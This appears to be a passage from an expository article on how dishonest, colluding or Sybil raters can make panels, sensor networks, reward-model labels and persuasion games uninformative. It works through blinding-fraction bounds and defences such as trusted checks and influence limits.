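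Suppose 50 of a panel's 80 raters are honest, with TPR = 0.8 and FPR = 0.2, and the other 30 are informed liars. If the item is bad, about 40 honest raters flag it and no liar does. If it is good, about 10 honest raters flag it and all 30 liars do. The combiner receives about 40 flags either way.

### Reversing one's own verdict

Dishonest raters need not reverse every verdict. Let P10 be the probability that a dishonest rater turns a pass into a flag, and P01 the probability of turning a flag into a pass. Working out the flag rates for bad and good items and subtracting gives

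J<sub>d</sub> = J(1 − P10 − P01), so panel's J = J[1 − ε(P10 + P01)].

A panel becomes uninformative when the fraction of dishonest raters, ε, equals 1/(P10 + P01), where P10 and P01 are the probabilities that a dishonest rater flips a verdict in each direction. Neither probability can exceed 1, so at least half the raters must be dishonest to silence the panel. Kailkhura and colleagues prove this as a lemma.

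When dishonest raters make up more than half the panel, they must report some verdicts truthfully to make the panel uninformative. If 80% of raters flip every verdict and J is 0.6, the panel's J is −0.36. A combiner that knows this can reverse the reports and get more information than it would from a panel with 25% flippers, whose J is 0.30. To leave the combiner with no information, the dishonest raters must choose flipping probabilities P10 and P01 that sum to 1/0.8 = 1.25, for example by reversing 62.5% of their verdicts at random. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2014) analyze this case in *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* and note that any pair of probabilities with the right sum will do. For example, dishonest raters could turn every pass into a flag and a quarter of their flags into passes.

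When dishonest raters make up less than half the panel, they do the most damage in this analysis by reversing all their ratings. Damage here means how slowly the best combiner's error rate falls as the panel grows.

### The general bound

Reports can take more than two values. Let P₁ be the distribution of honest reports on bad items and P₀ the distribution on good ones, and let Q₁ and Q₀ be whatever distributions the dishonest raters choose. The combiner can't tell the two cases apart if

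(1 − ε)P₁ + εQ₁ = (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ₀.

Rearranged, this becomes (1 − ε)(P₁ − P₀) = ε(Q₀ − Q₁). The dishonest raters have to cancel out the difference between the honest distributions. Write TV for the total variation distance between P₁ and P₀. The left side has size (1 − ε)TV, and the right side can't exceed ε, because no two distributions are more than 1 apart. Cancellation therefore requires (1 − ε)TV ≤ ε, or

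ε ≥ TV/(1 + TV).

Dishonest raters can achieve this bound by giving bad items the reports that are more common among good ones, and vice versa. With one-bit reports, TV equals J, which gives the 0.375 in the table. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) uses the same condition in reverse: an adversary with share ε can make any two distributions indistinguishable if the TV between them is at most ε/(1 − ε).

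The reviewers in the first section give low, middling and high marks to fraudulent papers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and to genuine papers with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The total variation distance between these two distributions is 0.4, so the blinding fraction is 0.4/1.4, or two sevenths. If a panel has 50 of these honest reviewers and 20 dishonest ones who give every fraudulent paper a high mark and every genuine paper a low one, both kinds of paper receive on average 25 low marks, 15 middling and 30 high.

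At the blinding fraction, adding raters does not help, because each report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the prior odds unchanged. Just below it, more raters do help, but the number required rises roughly as the inverse square of the panel's J. Suppose an honest rater's J is 0.6, which puts the blinding fraction for informed liars at 37.5%. If bad and good items are equally common and the combiner must be right 95% of the time, it needs 7 raters when all are honest, about 65 when 25% are informed liars, 1,700 at 35%, and 42,000 at 37%.

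When liars know the truth, the blinding fraction is near 50% only if an honest rater's whole report would nearly settle the question alone, because the formula gives 50% only when TV is 1. The fraction can be lower for single reports from fallible raters, as in the example with 50 honest raters and 30 liars, which works at any scale. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) therefore can't be right about such reports when it summarises Marano, Matta and Tong's (2009) result for sensors that know the truth as a blinding fraction that is always 50%, at least in very large networks. TV approaches 1 if each rater examines the same item many times, with independent errors, and reports every result. With J = 0.6 for a single look, the blinding fraction is 37.5% for one look, 44% for three and 47% for five.

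The bound never exceeds one half, but *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (Nadendla, Han and Varshney, 2013) derives much higher figures. If reports can take M values, its attacker must control (M − 1)/M of the sensors: 50% for one-bit reports, 75% for two-bit reports and 99.6% for eight-bit reports. The figures are higher because this attacker knows neither the truth nor how the sensors convert observations into symbols, so the best it can do is replace each symbol with one of the others at random.

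For the three-mark reviewers, such an attacker would need two thirds of the panel. Dishonest reviewers who know that a low mark suggests fraud need only half, because they can swap low marks for high ones. If they also know which papers are fraudulent, they need only two sevenths. Finer reports therefore give little security on a human panel, where everybody knows which end of the scale suggests fraud.

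### Contamination and the median

Peter Huber introduced the contamination model (1 − ε)P + εQ, with Q arbitrary, in the 1960s, and much of robust statistics still uses it. He also found the best test between two hypotheses when the data are contaminated. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) explains that this test clips each observation's likelihood ratio to fixed upper and lower limits, so that no single observation counts for too much. With one-bit reports, clipping makes every report count for less. A flag from a rater with TPR = 0.8 and FPR = 0.2 has a likelihood ratio of 4 without clipping. If a quarter of raters may be informed liars, the combiner should give the flag a ratio of 1.5, and if 37.5% may be, it should give the flag a ratio of 1.

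An adversary who sees the verdicts before choosing which raters to corrupt needs fewer of them than Huber's adversary, who cannot choose. With 100 raters and J = 0.6, about 80 flag a bad item and about 20 flag a good one. Removing 30 flags from the bad item or adding 30 to the good one gives about 50 in each case, so the blinding fraction falls from 37.5% to 30%, or TV/2. A proof in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) uses the fact that Huber contamination moves a distribution by a total variation distance of at most ε. The two contaminated distributions therefore can't be identical if the honest ones are more than 2ε apart, so neither adversary can blind the panel with a corrupt fraction below TV/2.

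The choice of model makes only a limited difference. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that, measured by the number of samples the best test needs, replacing a share ε of the data is never much more damaging than adding a share 2ε. They also show that an adversary who sees the whole sample before acting does no more damage than one who acts without seeing it but controls a slightly larger share. For choosing between two hypotheses, then, seeing the data helps the adversary much less than in the coin-tossing example of the first section.

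Huber's model also helps to explain a better-known threshold, the breakdown point, which is the smallest share of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. A single absurd value can do this to a mean, whereas for a median it takes half the data. A smaller share can still bias the median. Suppose honest estimates follow a bell curve around the true value, and 40% of raters report absurdly high values. The median of all the reports is then the value that five sixths of honest estimates fall below, which is about 0.97 standard deviations too high. If the dishonest raters report absurdly low values instead, the median is about 0.97 standard deviations too low. Two true values 1.93 standard deviations apart can therefore produce the same median.

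No other method could separate them either. Two bell curves that far apart have a TV of two thirds, and (2/3)/(5/3) is 0.4, the share of liars. With 10% liars, two values are indistinguishable only if they are at most 0.28 standard deviations apart. That gap grows without limit as ε approaches one half, the breakdown point. A panel with 40% liars can still tell a very large effect from none, but may miss a moderate one.

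Dishonest raters are harder to guard against when a panel scores each item on many criteria. Chen and colleagues show that if the median is taken on each criterion separately, the squared error that a given share of liars can cause grows in proportion to the number of criteria. Tukey's median, the point most central from every direction, avoids this growth, but its breakdown point with several criteria is one third.

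### What the combiner has to know

So far we have assumed that the combiner is tuned to ε and the attacker's strategy. A combiner that isn't may fail at a much smaller ε than the one at which the votes become uninformative. Suppose 37.5% of raters pass everything without looking, and the rest have TPR = 0.8 and FPR = 0.2. About 50% of the panel flags a bad item and 12.5% flags a good one. A combiner tuned to these rates can reject any item that more than 30% of raters flag, and in a large panel it will almost never be wrong. A majority vote misses half the bad items, and with a slightly larger share of lazy passers it misses nearly all of them. Lazy passers know no more about the items than guessers do, but they can defeat a majority vote, which would otherwise take informed liars.

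Kailkhura and colleagues study this situation in small panels and prove that, under a majority vote and some limits on ε, the most damaging attack is always to turn every pass into a flag, turn every flag into a pass, or reverse everything. Which of these is worst depends on the parameters. One of their examples has 11 raters with TPR = 0.8 and FPR = 0.1, 37% of raters dishonest, and 60% of items bad. A direct calculation gives an error rate of 27% if the dishonest raters reverse everything and 29% if they always pass, compared with 0.7% if no raters are dishonest.

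Kailkhura and colleagues suggest that a combiner could estimate ε from reports over time. This has limits, because reversing every verdict leaves the pattern of agreement unchanged. If TPR = 1 − FPR and bad items are as common as good ones, the combiner can't distinguish a panel with 80% flippers from one with 20% without some outside reason to believe that most raters are honest.

An upper bound on ε is enough to guarantee a minimum level of performance. The 2014 analysis shows that a combiner designed for the largest plausible share does at least as well, in a large panel, as it would if the share were that large. Underestimating ε can make a test useless. Vallinayagam and colleagues construct an example, with reports that take three values, in which the best test for one share has error rates that add up to almost 1, as they would for a coin toss, when the true share is higher by a vanishingly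 small proportion. Overestimating ε may mean using far more raters than necessary, because the number of samples needed can rise steeply when ε rises only slightly. However, Vallinayagam and colleagues also show that a sufficiently small share of contamination barely changes the number of samples needed.

### Small panels and repeated reports

If each rater has a 0.25 probability of being an informed liar, the share of liars is usually close to 25% on a large panel but can be far from it on a small one. Liars hold a majority on 16% of three-rater panels and practically never on panels of 101.

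The lemma also assumes that each rater is dishonest independently of the others. If the exact number of dishonest raters is known, the verdicts can sometimes be informative even when half the raters are dishonest. For example, if two raters have TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.5 and exactly one of them is a flipper, they disagree on 82% of bad items but only 50% of good ones, so disagreement is evidence that the item is bad. *Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* (2015) derives the best way to combine reports in both situations, and finds that reversing every verdict is not always the most harmful strategy.

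A dishonest rater who knows the truth can close this loophole by behaving exactly like an honest rater who faces the opposite kind of item, flagging half of the bad items and 90% of the good ones. Whatever the truth, the combiner then sees one rater who behaves as if the item is bad and one who behaves as if it is good. The same imitation works on a panel of any size if exactly half the raters are dishonest. It is the most general reason why one half is a barrier for a combiner with nothing but the reports to go on. (Trusted checks can break the symmetry, as the next section explains.)

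When fewer than half the raters are dishonest, a combiner that sees the same raters judge many items can do better than the one-shot formulas suggest. Kallas surveys defences that count how often each sensor disagrees with the group's decision and exclude those that disagree too often. One defence, which used a majority vote, could have a more than 95% chance of excluding an attacker when attackers made up less than 40% of the network, and it almost never excluded honest sensors. Such a defence depends on the group being mostly right, because otherwise it would exclude the honest raters.

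Dishonest raters can respond by lying less often. In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (2015), the combiner decides about a series of states together, and attackers sometimes do better by making their reports as uninformative as possible than by reversing every verdict. Since a combiner can reverse the reports of a known liar, repeated verdicts can lead attackers to guess instead of always lying, and guessing does less damage to the panel's J.

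### Collusion

Flippers who can talk to one another may become informed liars. Suppose 25 dishonest raters, each with J = 0.6, compare their honest verdicts before they report. If their errors are independent, the majority verdict is right 99.96% of the time. If they all report the opposite of that verdict, the share of dishonest raters needed to silence the panel falls from one half to almost exactly 37.5%.

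Large panels of weak raters are more vulnerable to colluders who pool their judgments. Suppose a panel has 10,000 honest raters with TPR = 0.55 and FPR = 0.45, and 1,000 colluders who are individually no more accurate. About 5,500 of the honest raters flag a bad item and 4,500 flag a good one, so by themselves they would almost never reach the wrong decision. But the colluders' pooled verdict is right 99.9% of the time. If they all flag the items they believe to be good and pass the ones they believe to be bad, the total is about 5,500 flags in either case. Pooling many weak judgments makes the panel accurate, but it does the same for any large group of colluders within it, and here one rater in eleven is enough to make the flag count uninformative.

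### Averages and networks

When raters send numbers, a combiner that averages them may fail at a much lower share. Kailkhura, Brahma and Varshney (2015), in *Consensus based Detection in the Presence of Data Falsification Attacks*, study sensors that report signal strength and pass readings to their neighbours until the whole network settles on a weighted average. Dishonest sensors know the truth. With probability P they add an amount D to their reading when there is no signal, and subtract D when there is one. If all sensors have equal weight, and a signal raises an honest reading by δ on average, the dishonest sensors shift the difference between the two cases by 2εPD. The average therefore stops distinguishing between them when

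ε = δ/(2PD).

The further dishonest sensors shift their readings, the fewer of them it takes to make the average useless. If δ is 10 points and dishonest sensors always shift their readings by 50, a tenth of the network is enough. In a simulated network of six sensors, two dishonest ones could do this.

In that study, "blind" means that the average has the same expected value with and without a signal. This is a weaker condition than zero information, because the individual readings may still reveal the truth. Readings 50 points out of line are easy to spot, so a median or a clipped average would do better. Kallas similarly censors the data. A low blinding fraction for an average may therefore only show that the readings should be combined another way, though TV/(1 + TV) still limits what any other method can achieve.

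The network can also give some raters more influence than others. In the usual version of the averaging algorithm, each sensor sets its own weight, so a dishonest sensor can claim a large one. Kailkhura, Brahma and Varshney propose that neighbours set the weights instead.

In a hierarchy, raters near the top can falsify the reports of everyone below them. *Distributed Detection in Tree Networks* (2014) therefore states the condition for blinding in terms of the share of individual decisions that the adversary falsifies. Suppose 100 reviewers report through four section heads, each of whom relays 25 verdicts. Two corrupt heads who reverse every verdict they relay are only 2 of the 104 people involved, but they falsify half the verdicts and leave the editor with two sections that contradict the other two.

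## Can an honest minority of raters still be heard?

When honest raters make up less than half of a panel, the dishonest ones can produce a rival set of ratings that looks just as genuine. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) describes a method in which the dishonest raters all work from the same shuffled list of items, so that item 17, for example, gets the rating item 42 deserves. They otherwise behave like honest raters, with the same error rates, so they agree with one another as often as the honest raters do. Knowing how common bad items are doesn't expose them, because shuffling leaves the number of flagged items unchanged. It can expose raters who reverse every verdict, because they flag too many items or too few.

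Suppose 200 of 1,000 raters are honest, so ε is 0.8. The other 800 could split into four groups of 200, each with its own shuffled list. Someone who sees only the ratings would then find five equally coherent groups and could do no better than choose one at random. Always choosing the largest group would be worse, since all 800 could use the same list. But the ratings still narrow the possibilities to five, and choosing among five takes little outside information.

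### Breaking the tie

Steinhardt and colleagues imagine a manager who wants the best items from a large pool, such as the best tenth of a set of written answers. The manager can judge only a few personally and relies on raters for the rest. At least a fraction 1 − ε of the raters are honest, meaning that they err independently and broadly share the manager's standards. Honest raters may be harsher or more lenient than the manager, or match the manager's yes-or-no verdicts only 60% of the time, as long as they tend to prefer the items the manager finds clearly better. The other raters can collude and can know exactly how the honest ones behave.

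Honest raters roughly agree on how the items rank, so they form one cluster containing at least 1 − ε of all raters. There can be at most 1/(1 − ε) separate clusters of that size, or five if 20% of raters are honest. The manager judges a few items chosen at random and keeps the cluster that agrees best with those judgments.

In the example with 1,000 raters, suppose that everyone rates every item and half of the items are bad. The manager can then identify the honest group with nine checks. The pooled verdict of the 200 honest raters is almost always right, so it matches the manager's all nine times. A group with a shuffled list is right about a random item half the time, so it matches all nine with probability 1/512, and the chance that any of the four such groups does so is below 1%. If only a tenth of the items are bad, a shuffled group is right 82% of the time, mostly because it passes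 items that happen to be good, and the manager needs 31 checks to keep that chance below 1%.

The manager could save effort by checking only items on which the groups disagree. Each such check rules out at least one group, so four checks are always enough if the honest group's pooled verdict is right on those items. This also works against a dishonest group that copies the honest verdicts on 99% of items and lies about the rest. It would take about 460 random checks to expose one such group with 99% confidence.

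Many crowdsourcing platforms test raters with gold questions, whose answers the platform already knows. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that gold questions don't suit tasks with many good answers, such as translating a paragraph, and may fail when raters collude. The manager's checks don't need an answer key prepared in advance, and the same few checks test every rater. The manager should check items only after all the ratings are in, because raters who knew which items would be checked could rate those honestly and lie about the rest.

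In a large pool, two honest raters may have no items in common, so nobody can find the clusters by comparing raters in pairs. Steinhardt and colleagues instead put all the ratings in a mostly empty table, with a row for each rater and a column for each item. Their algorithm predicts which items each rater would put at the top. It fits the known ratings as closely as it can while limiting the table's nuclear norm, a stand-in for its rank, to keep the number of distinct patterns among the rows small. The honest rows should then be nearly identical. The algorithm scores every row against the manager's own ratings and averages the best-scoring fraction 1 − ε. It also caps the number of items each row can select. Without the cap, a spammer who gave top marks to a random half of the pool would have more influence than an honest rater who gave them to a deserving tenth.

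### What recovery costs

Let β be the fraction of items that the manager wants to keep, and τ the loss in average quality that the manager will accept, on a scale from 0 to 1. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 99%, the method finds a set of the right size whose average quality is within τ of the best possible, if

ratings per rater ≥ constant × 1/[β(1 − ε)³τ⁴]

ratings by the manager ≥ constant × log(1/[(1 − ε)βτ])/(βτ²).

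Neither bound depends on the number of items, provided that the number of raters grows with it. (If there are more items than raters, each rater's load rises in proportion, since someone has to rate every item.) The manager's load stays constant because the manager chooses among at most 1/(1 − ε) groups of raters. The raters' load stays constant because a new item adds only one unknown for each group, its opinion of the item, and the new rater who comes with the item supplies enough ratings to determine those opinions.

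A falling honest share costs the raters much more than the manager:

| Honest share | Most groups of that size | Random checks needed (half of items bad) | 1/(1 − ε)³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 20% | 5 | 9 | 125 |
| 5% | 20 | 11 | 8,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 14 | 1,000,000 |

The third column repeats the calculation for nine checks. That calculation assumes that the manager is always right and that the dishonest groups use shuffled lists. The theorem also covers subtler attacks and a manager who makes random errors, so its bounds are far higher. With 20% honest raters, β = τ = 0.1 and both constants set to 1, it requires about 6,200 ratings from the manager and 12.5 million from each rater. If the pool had fewer than 12.5 million items, each rater could rate all of them. Steinhardt and colleagues doubt that the bound for raters is the best possible, and the formula they hope for would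 reduce it to about 1,600. Until someone proves that formula, the theorem shows mainly that recovery is possible in principle.

The guarantee also concerns average quality, so a group of raters who want one particular bad item selected may succeed without lowering the average by as much as τ.

### Short lists and trusted data

The same two steps work for many other estimation problems. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) assumes that only a fraction 1 − ε of a dataset comes from the source of interest and that the rest could be anything. In list-decodable learning, the algorithm returns a short list of answers, at least one of which must be accurate. In semi-verified learning, it can also use a few trusted data points to pick from the list. The list can be short because bad data either resembles the good data, and so can't shift the answer much, or looks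 very different and forms its own cluster.

Picking the right answer from a list of m takes about log m trusted points. Conversely, if k trusted points would be enough to solve a problem, one can guess which data to trust and produce a list of about 1/(1 − ε)^k answers. If three points are enough and 20% of the data is honest, about one random triple in 125 is entirely honest, so a few hundred triples will almost certainly include one.

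The best answer on a short list can still be some way off. When estimating a mean, Charikar and colleagues guarantee an error of roughly σ/√(1 − ε), where σ measures the spread of the honest data, so the bound doubles as the honest share falls from 20% to 5%. Collecting more data of the same quality doesn't remove this error. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that a longer list does, at least when the honest data follow a bell curve with the same known spread in every direction. To get within τ standard deviations of the truth, the list needs about

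exp(constant × log²(1/(1 − ε))/τ²)

answers, and no method can manage with far fewer. With 20% honest data and the constant set to 1, that is 13 answers for an error of one standard deviation and about 32,000 for half of one.

Choosing from the longer list takes roughly 40 trusted points. Averaging trusted points alone would achieve the same accuracy with about four points per quantity estimated, so the untrusted data is worth using only if there are more than about ten quantities to estimate. In the manager's problem, each item's quality is a separate quantity, which is why a few checks can be so valuable.

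### Judging raters by their agreement

Many statistical methods for crowdsourcing try to replace trusted judgments with data on how often raters agree. If each rater answers yes-or-no questions with a fixed accuracy p, we can define skill as s = 2p − 1. Two raters who err independently then agree with probability (1 + s₁s₂)/2, which is 62% for accuracies of 80% and 70%. We can therefore calculate the products of raters' skills from their agreement rates, and work out the skills from enough of these products. As before, though, agreement alone can't show whether the raters are mostly right or mostly wrong, so determining that requires other information.

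Ma and Olshevsky (2020) settle this question in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* by assuming that most raters are honest. Their algorithm repeatedly re-estimates each rater's skill from their agreement with the others, discarding the most extreme values each time. It clearly outperformed twelve earlier methods in tests with simulated adversaries.

One trusted rater can replace the assumption of an honest majority. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, use agreement rates to split raters into two groups, then treat the group containing the trusted rater as honest. In principle, this works with any number of adversaries if there are slightly more honest raters than the square of the number of answer categories, so ten would be enough for three categories. They tested the method on simulated data and six real datasets,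 adding simulated adversaries to both. With a trusted rater, it was more accurate than the other methods at most adversarial shares, including some above one half.

These adversaries colluded by all giving the same wrong answers, a cruder strategy than copying honest raters with a shuffled list. When they imitated honest raters on most items and corrupted only a few, the algorithm put everyone in one group and detected no adversaries. Traganitis and Giannakis also have not yet proved how well the method works.

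### A few clean labels for a reward model

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a little trusted data to train reward models from unreliable feedback. Each label says whether a single answer is good or bad. For a given answer, let μ be the probability that a "good" label has turned into "bad", and ν the probability of the reverse. The label's J is then 1 − μ − ν. Both probabilities can differ from answer to answer, and the noisy labels alone generally don't determine them.

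Pan and colleagues therefore set aside clean labels for 5% of the training data. They train a model to predict μ and ν for each answer, adjusting it until the labels it recovers from the noisy data resemble the clean labels on similar answers. They then train the reward model with a formula that cancels the average effect of the flips. The formula divides by J, so it works only if J is above zero for every answer.

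They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model explains, which is negative for a model that does worse than always predicting the average. Training on the uncorrected noisy labels gave an R² of −0.19, 0.38 and 0.65 on three datasets, and the new method raised these to 0.34, 0.48 and 0.80. Much of this improvement may not require clean labels, since the best method that used none reached 0.29, 0.46 and 0.77. Pan and colleagues also used the reward models to train a small language model, Qwen3-8B, and tested it with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Its safety score was 0.79 with the new method and 0.67 with uncorrected labels.

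In a separate test, they varied the flip rate from 5% to 20%. Even at 20%, and with clean labels for only about 1% of the data, R² stayed above 0.47 on the second dataset and above 0.80 on the third. This is encouraging for ordinary noise, but at these flip rates the labels still have an average J of at least 0.6, and the flips were simulated rather than chosen by an adversary. The main comparison also leaves out a reward model trained on the clean labels alone, so it is hard to tell how much the noisy 95% contributed. (A later section looks at reward noise more broadly.)

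### When the trusted judgments are wrong

If the manager in the first example misjudges 10% of items at random, the number of checks needed rises from nine to about 20. Predictable mistakes are much worse. Suppose the manager always falls for a certain kind of polished but false answer, which makes up 10% of the pool. A dishonest group that has noticed this can endorse those answers and be honest about everything else. It will then match the manager on every check, while the honest group matches on only 90%, and more checks will make the manager more confident in the dishonest group.

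Sometimes no single group can be called the honest one. Raters with unusual but sincere tastes also form a cluster, and the manager's checks will reject it. The protocol in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* does not have to choose between groups. Its users repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another, and its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible preferences can coexist.

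### Buying a larger share

So far ε has been the share of dishonest raters, but an online system counts accounts, and one person can open many. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, proves limits on how well a system can prevent this without a trusted authority to vouch for identities. If the system requires each account to do work that uses computing power or storage, an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can still run ten accounts. If it doesn't test all accounts at once, the attacker can reuse the same resources to open any number. Letting existing accounts vouch for new ones doesn't help either, because an attacker with enough accounts to vouch for one newcomer can use them to vouch for any number.

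Douceur concludes that a system may tolerate a much smaller share of dishonest people than of dishonest accounts. In the previous section, informed liars could make a panel of raters with J = 0.6 uninformative once they were 37.5% of it. If 1,000 honest people have one account each, reaching that share takes 600 false accounts. Sixty people, under 6% of everyone involved, could run ten each.

False accounts can also make an honest minority harder to recover. Suppose that 200 honest raters face 800 false accounts, and the attacker adds another 19,000, so that the honest share falls from 20% to 1%. The manager needs only 14 random checks instead of nine. But if the pool of items is large and stays the same, the theorem's bound on each rater's work rises 400-fold. (The cube of the 20-fold drop in the honest share contributes a factor of 8,000, which is divided by 20 because 20 times as many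 accounts share the items.) If the true requirement grows at a similar rate, an attacker who can't fool the manager could still overwhelm the honest raters with work.

The alternative is to give new accounts almost no influence until they have proved useful. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), describe how a recommender system can do this, with the user's own ratings playing the part of the manager's checks. When the user rates an item, the system works out how much each earlier rating improved or worsened its prediction. It then limits each rater's influence on the next item so that the harm the rater could do never exceeds the good the rater has done so far plus a small allowance of c/n. An attacker with n accounts can therefore do at most c of net damage, whatever the share of honest raters.

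This limit applies to total damage, so an attacker could earn credit by rating many unimportant items helpfully, then use it to distort the prediction for one that matters. The limit also counts only each rating's immediate effect on the prediction. Resnick and Sami note that a false rating may distort later predictions too, and they leave that problem open.

The system mostly ignores honest newcomers' ratings at first. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(n/c). The logarithm arises because a rater with more influence can earn credit faster, so influence can compound. If c = 1 and a rater's allowance doubles at a steady pace, it takes ten doublings to grow from 1/1,000 to 1 and twenty to grow from 1/1,000,000. In this example, protecting against a thousand times as many false accounts only doubles the loss for each rater. Even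 so, on a site where most people rate only a handful of items, the system would discard most of the information in honest ratings.

Resnick and Sami show that this loss is unavoidable. In the worst case, any system with the same protection must discard information proportional to log(n/c) from every honest rater, because it takes many ratings to tell a well-informed rater from a lucky guesser. If an attacker can open unlimited accounts, a system that bounds the damage has to ignore honest raters altogether.

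## What happens when senders choose their messages to persuade?

The dishonest raters discussed so far followed fixed rules and wanted the verdict to be wrong. A sender who is selling a car or applying for a licence usually wants the receiver to make a particular decision, and doesn't mind whether the receiver learns the truth. A receiver who knows this will discount the message, and the sender will choose the message with that discount in mind. Economists look for an equilibrium of this game, in which the receiver draws correct inferences from the messages and neither side could do better by acting differently.

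### Cheap talk

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad. The prosecutor wants every defendant convicted. Suppose the prosecutor knows who is guilty and simply tells the judge. If the judge convicted whenever the prosecutor alleged guilt, the prosecutor would allege it in every case, and the allegation would carry no information. The judge therefore ignores it and acquits everyone.

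Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender can send it freely and the receiver can't check it. As Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT, a cheap-talk game always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information. If the receiver chooses between two actions and the sender always wants the same one, the game has only babbling equilibria.

Some information can get through when the two sides' interests partly coincide. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, show that the sender then reports, in effect, only which of several intervals the truth lies in. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024), in *Bayesian Bullshit*, consider a case where the truth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the sender wants the receiver to overestimate it by b. With two messages, "low" and "high", the dividing line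 is at 0.5 − 2b. If b is 0.1, the line is at 0.3, and the receiver estimates 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A sender who knows the truth is 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, which is halfway between those two, and so has no reason to prefer either message. At b = 0.25, the line reaches zero and the messages carry no information.

Every message in this example comes from the same biased sender, so how much the messages reveal depends on the size of the bias, not on the share of bad inputs. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) studies senders who want to inform as well as persuade. It finds that even a slight wish to persuade can make communication much less accurate when the sender can't commit to a policy in advance.

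### Committing to a test

Kamenica and Gentzkow give the prosecutor more power. Before learning anything about the defendant, the prosecutor chooses an investigation and must then report the result honestly. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are not. An incriminated defendant is guilty with probability one half, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the prosecutor gets 60 convictions.

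This investigation has a J of 4/7 and gives the judge 0.28 bits of information per defendant. But the judge is right in 70% of cases, the same as if they acquitted everyone. In the terms of the first section, the channel is informative but has no decision value. This is because the prosecutor designed the investigation to be only just convincing enough for the judge to convict.

The prosecutor needs the power to commit because the plan treats identical defendants differently, incriminating some innocent people and clearing others. After learning that a defendant was innocent, the prosecutor would always prefer to incriminate. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2024) proves more generally that, apart from exceptional cases, a sender gains nothing from commitment if and only if some optimal plan gives every state of the world a single message. A school that benefits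 from committing to a grading policy must therefore want to give different grades to some equally able students. The paper also calculates that, when there are many possible states, commitment has no value for about a quarter of all combinations of preferences if the receiver has two actions, and for about one in 27 if the receiver has three.

### A central bank under pressure

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, study the range between cheap talk and full commitment. A country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The economy is good or bad with equal probability, and the firm's profits are:

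| | Good economy | Bad economy |
|---|---|---|
| Large investment (2 units) | 1 | −1 |
| Small investment (1 unit) | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| No investment | 0 | 0 |

The firm's best choice is the large investment if the economy is good with probability at least 3/4, no investment if that probability is at most 1/4, and the small investment in between. When two choices are equally good, the firm is assumed to pick the larger. Without any news, it makes the small investment and expects a profit of 1/4.

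The leader asks the central bank for a report and announces publicly how the bank will produce it. The bank follows the announced procedure with probability χ, called its credibility. Otherwise the leader learns the state of the economy and dictates the message, so the adversarial share ε is 1 − χ. The firm can't tell whether the leader dictated the message.

If χ = 1, the leader's best report gives good news with probability 3/4 when the economy is good and 1/4 when it is bad. Good news raises the probability of a good economy to 3/4, and the firm makes the large investment. Bad news lowers it to 1/4, which is still high enough for the firm to make the small investment. Average investment rises from 1 to 1.5.

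If χ = 2/3, the same report no longer works. The leader would dictate good news whenever possible, so good news would appear with probability 5/6 in a good economy and 1/2 in a bad one. The probability of a good economy after good news would be only 5/8. To make good news convincing, the leader has to ask for a more informative report. Suppose the bank's own report is fully revealing, with good news if and only if the economy is good. The firm then sees good news in every good economy, and in a bad one only when the leader has dictated it, which happens with probability 1 − χ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a good economy after good news is

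½ / [½ + ½(1 − χ)] = 1/(2 − χ).

At χ = 2/3 this is exactly 3/4. The firm sees good news two thirds of the time and makes the large investment each time, so average investment is 4/3.

Below χ = 2/3, good news isn't convincing enough to bring the large investment, even from a fully revealing report. At χ = 0.65, good news would lead to the small investment and bad news to none, for an average investment of 0.675. A report that reveals nothing leads to an investment of 1, so the leader asks for that instead. Once the leader dictates more than a third of reports, the leader's best equilibrium conveys no information.

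The same argument gives a simple rule for a sender who wants to bring the receiver up to some required level of confidence. Good news from a fully revealing report has a likelihood ratio of 1/ε, so it is convincing enough only if

ε ≤ prior odds / required odds.

The firm's prior odds of a good economy are 1 and its required odds are 3, so the limit is one third. The judge's prior odds of guilt are 3/7 and the required odds are 1, so the prosecutor could dictate up to 43% of results. This limit depends on the decision the receiver faces, unlike the blinding fraction of a panel.

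### What collapses

The table shows what happens as the leader dictates more reports. The last column shows what the firm would earn if someone else could make the leader ask for a fully revealing report, which the leader would still sometimes override.

| Share the leader dictates | Average investment | Firm's profit | Firm's profit if the bank's own report must be fully revealing |
|---|---|---|---|
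| 0% | 1.50 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
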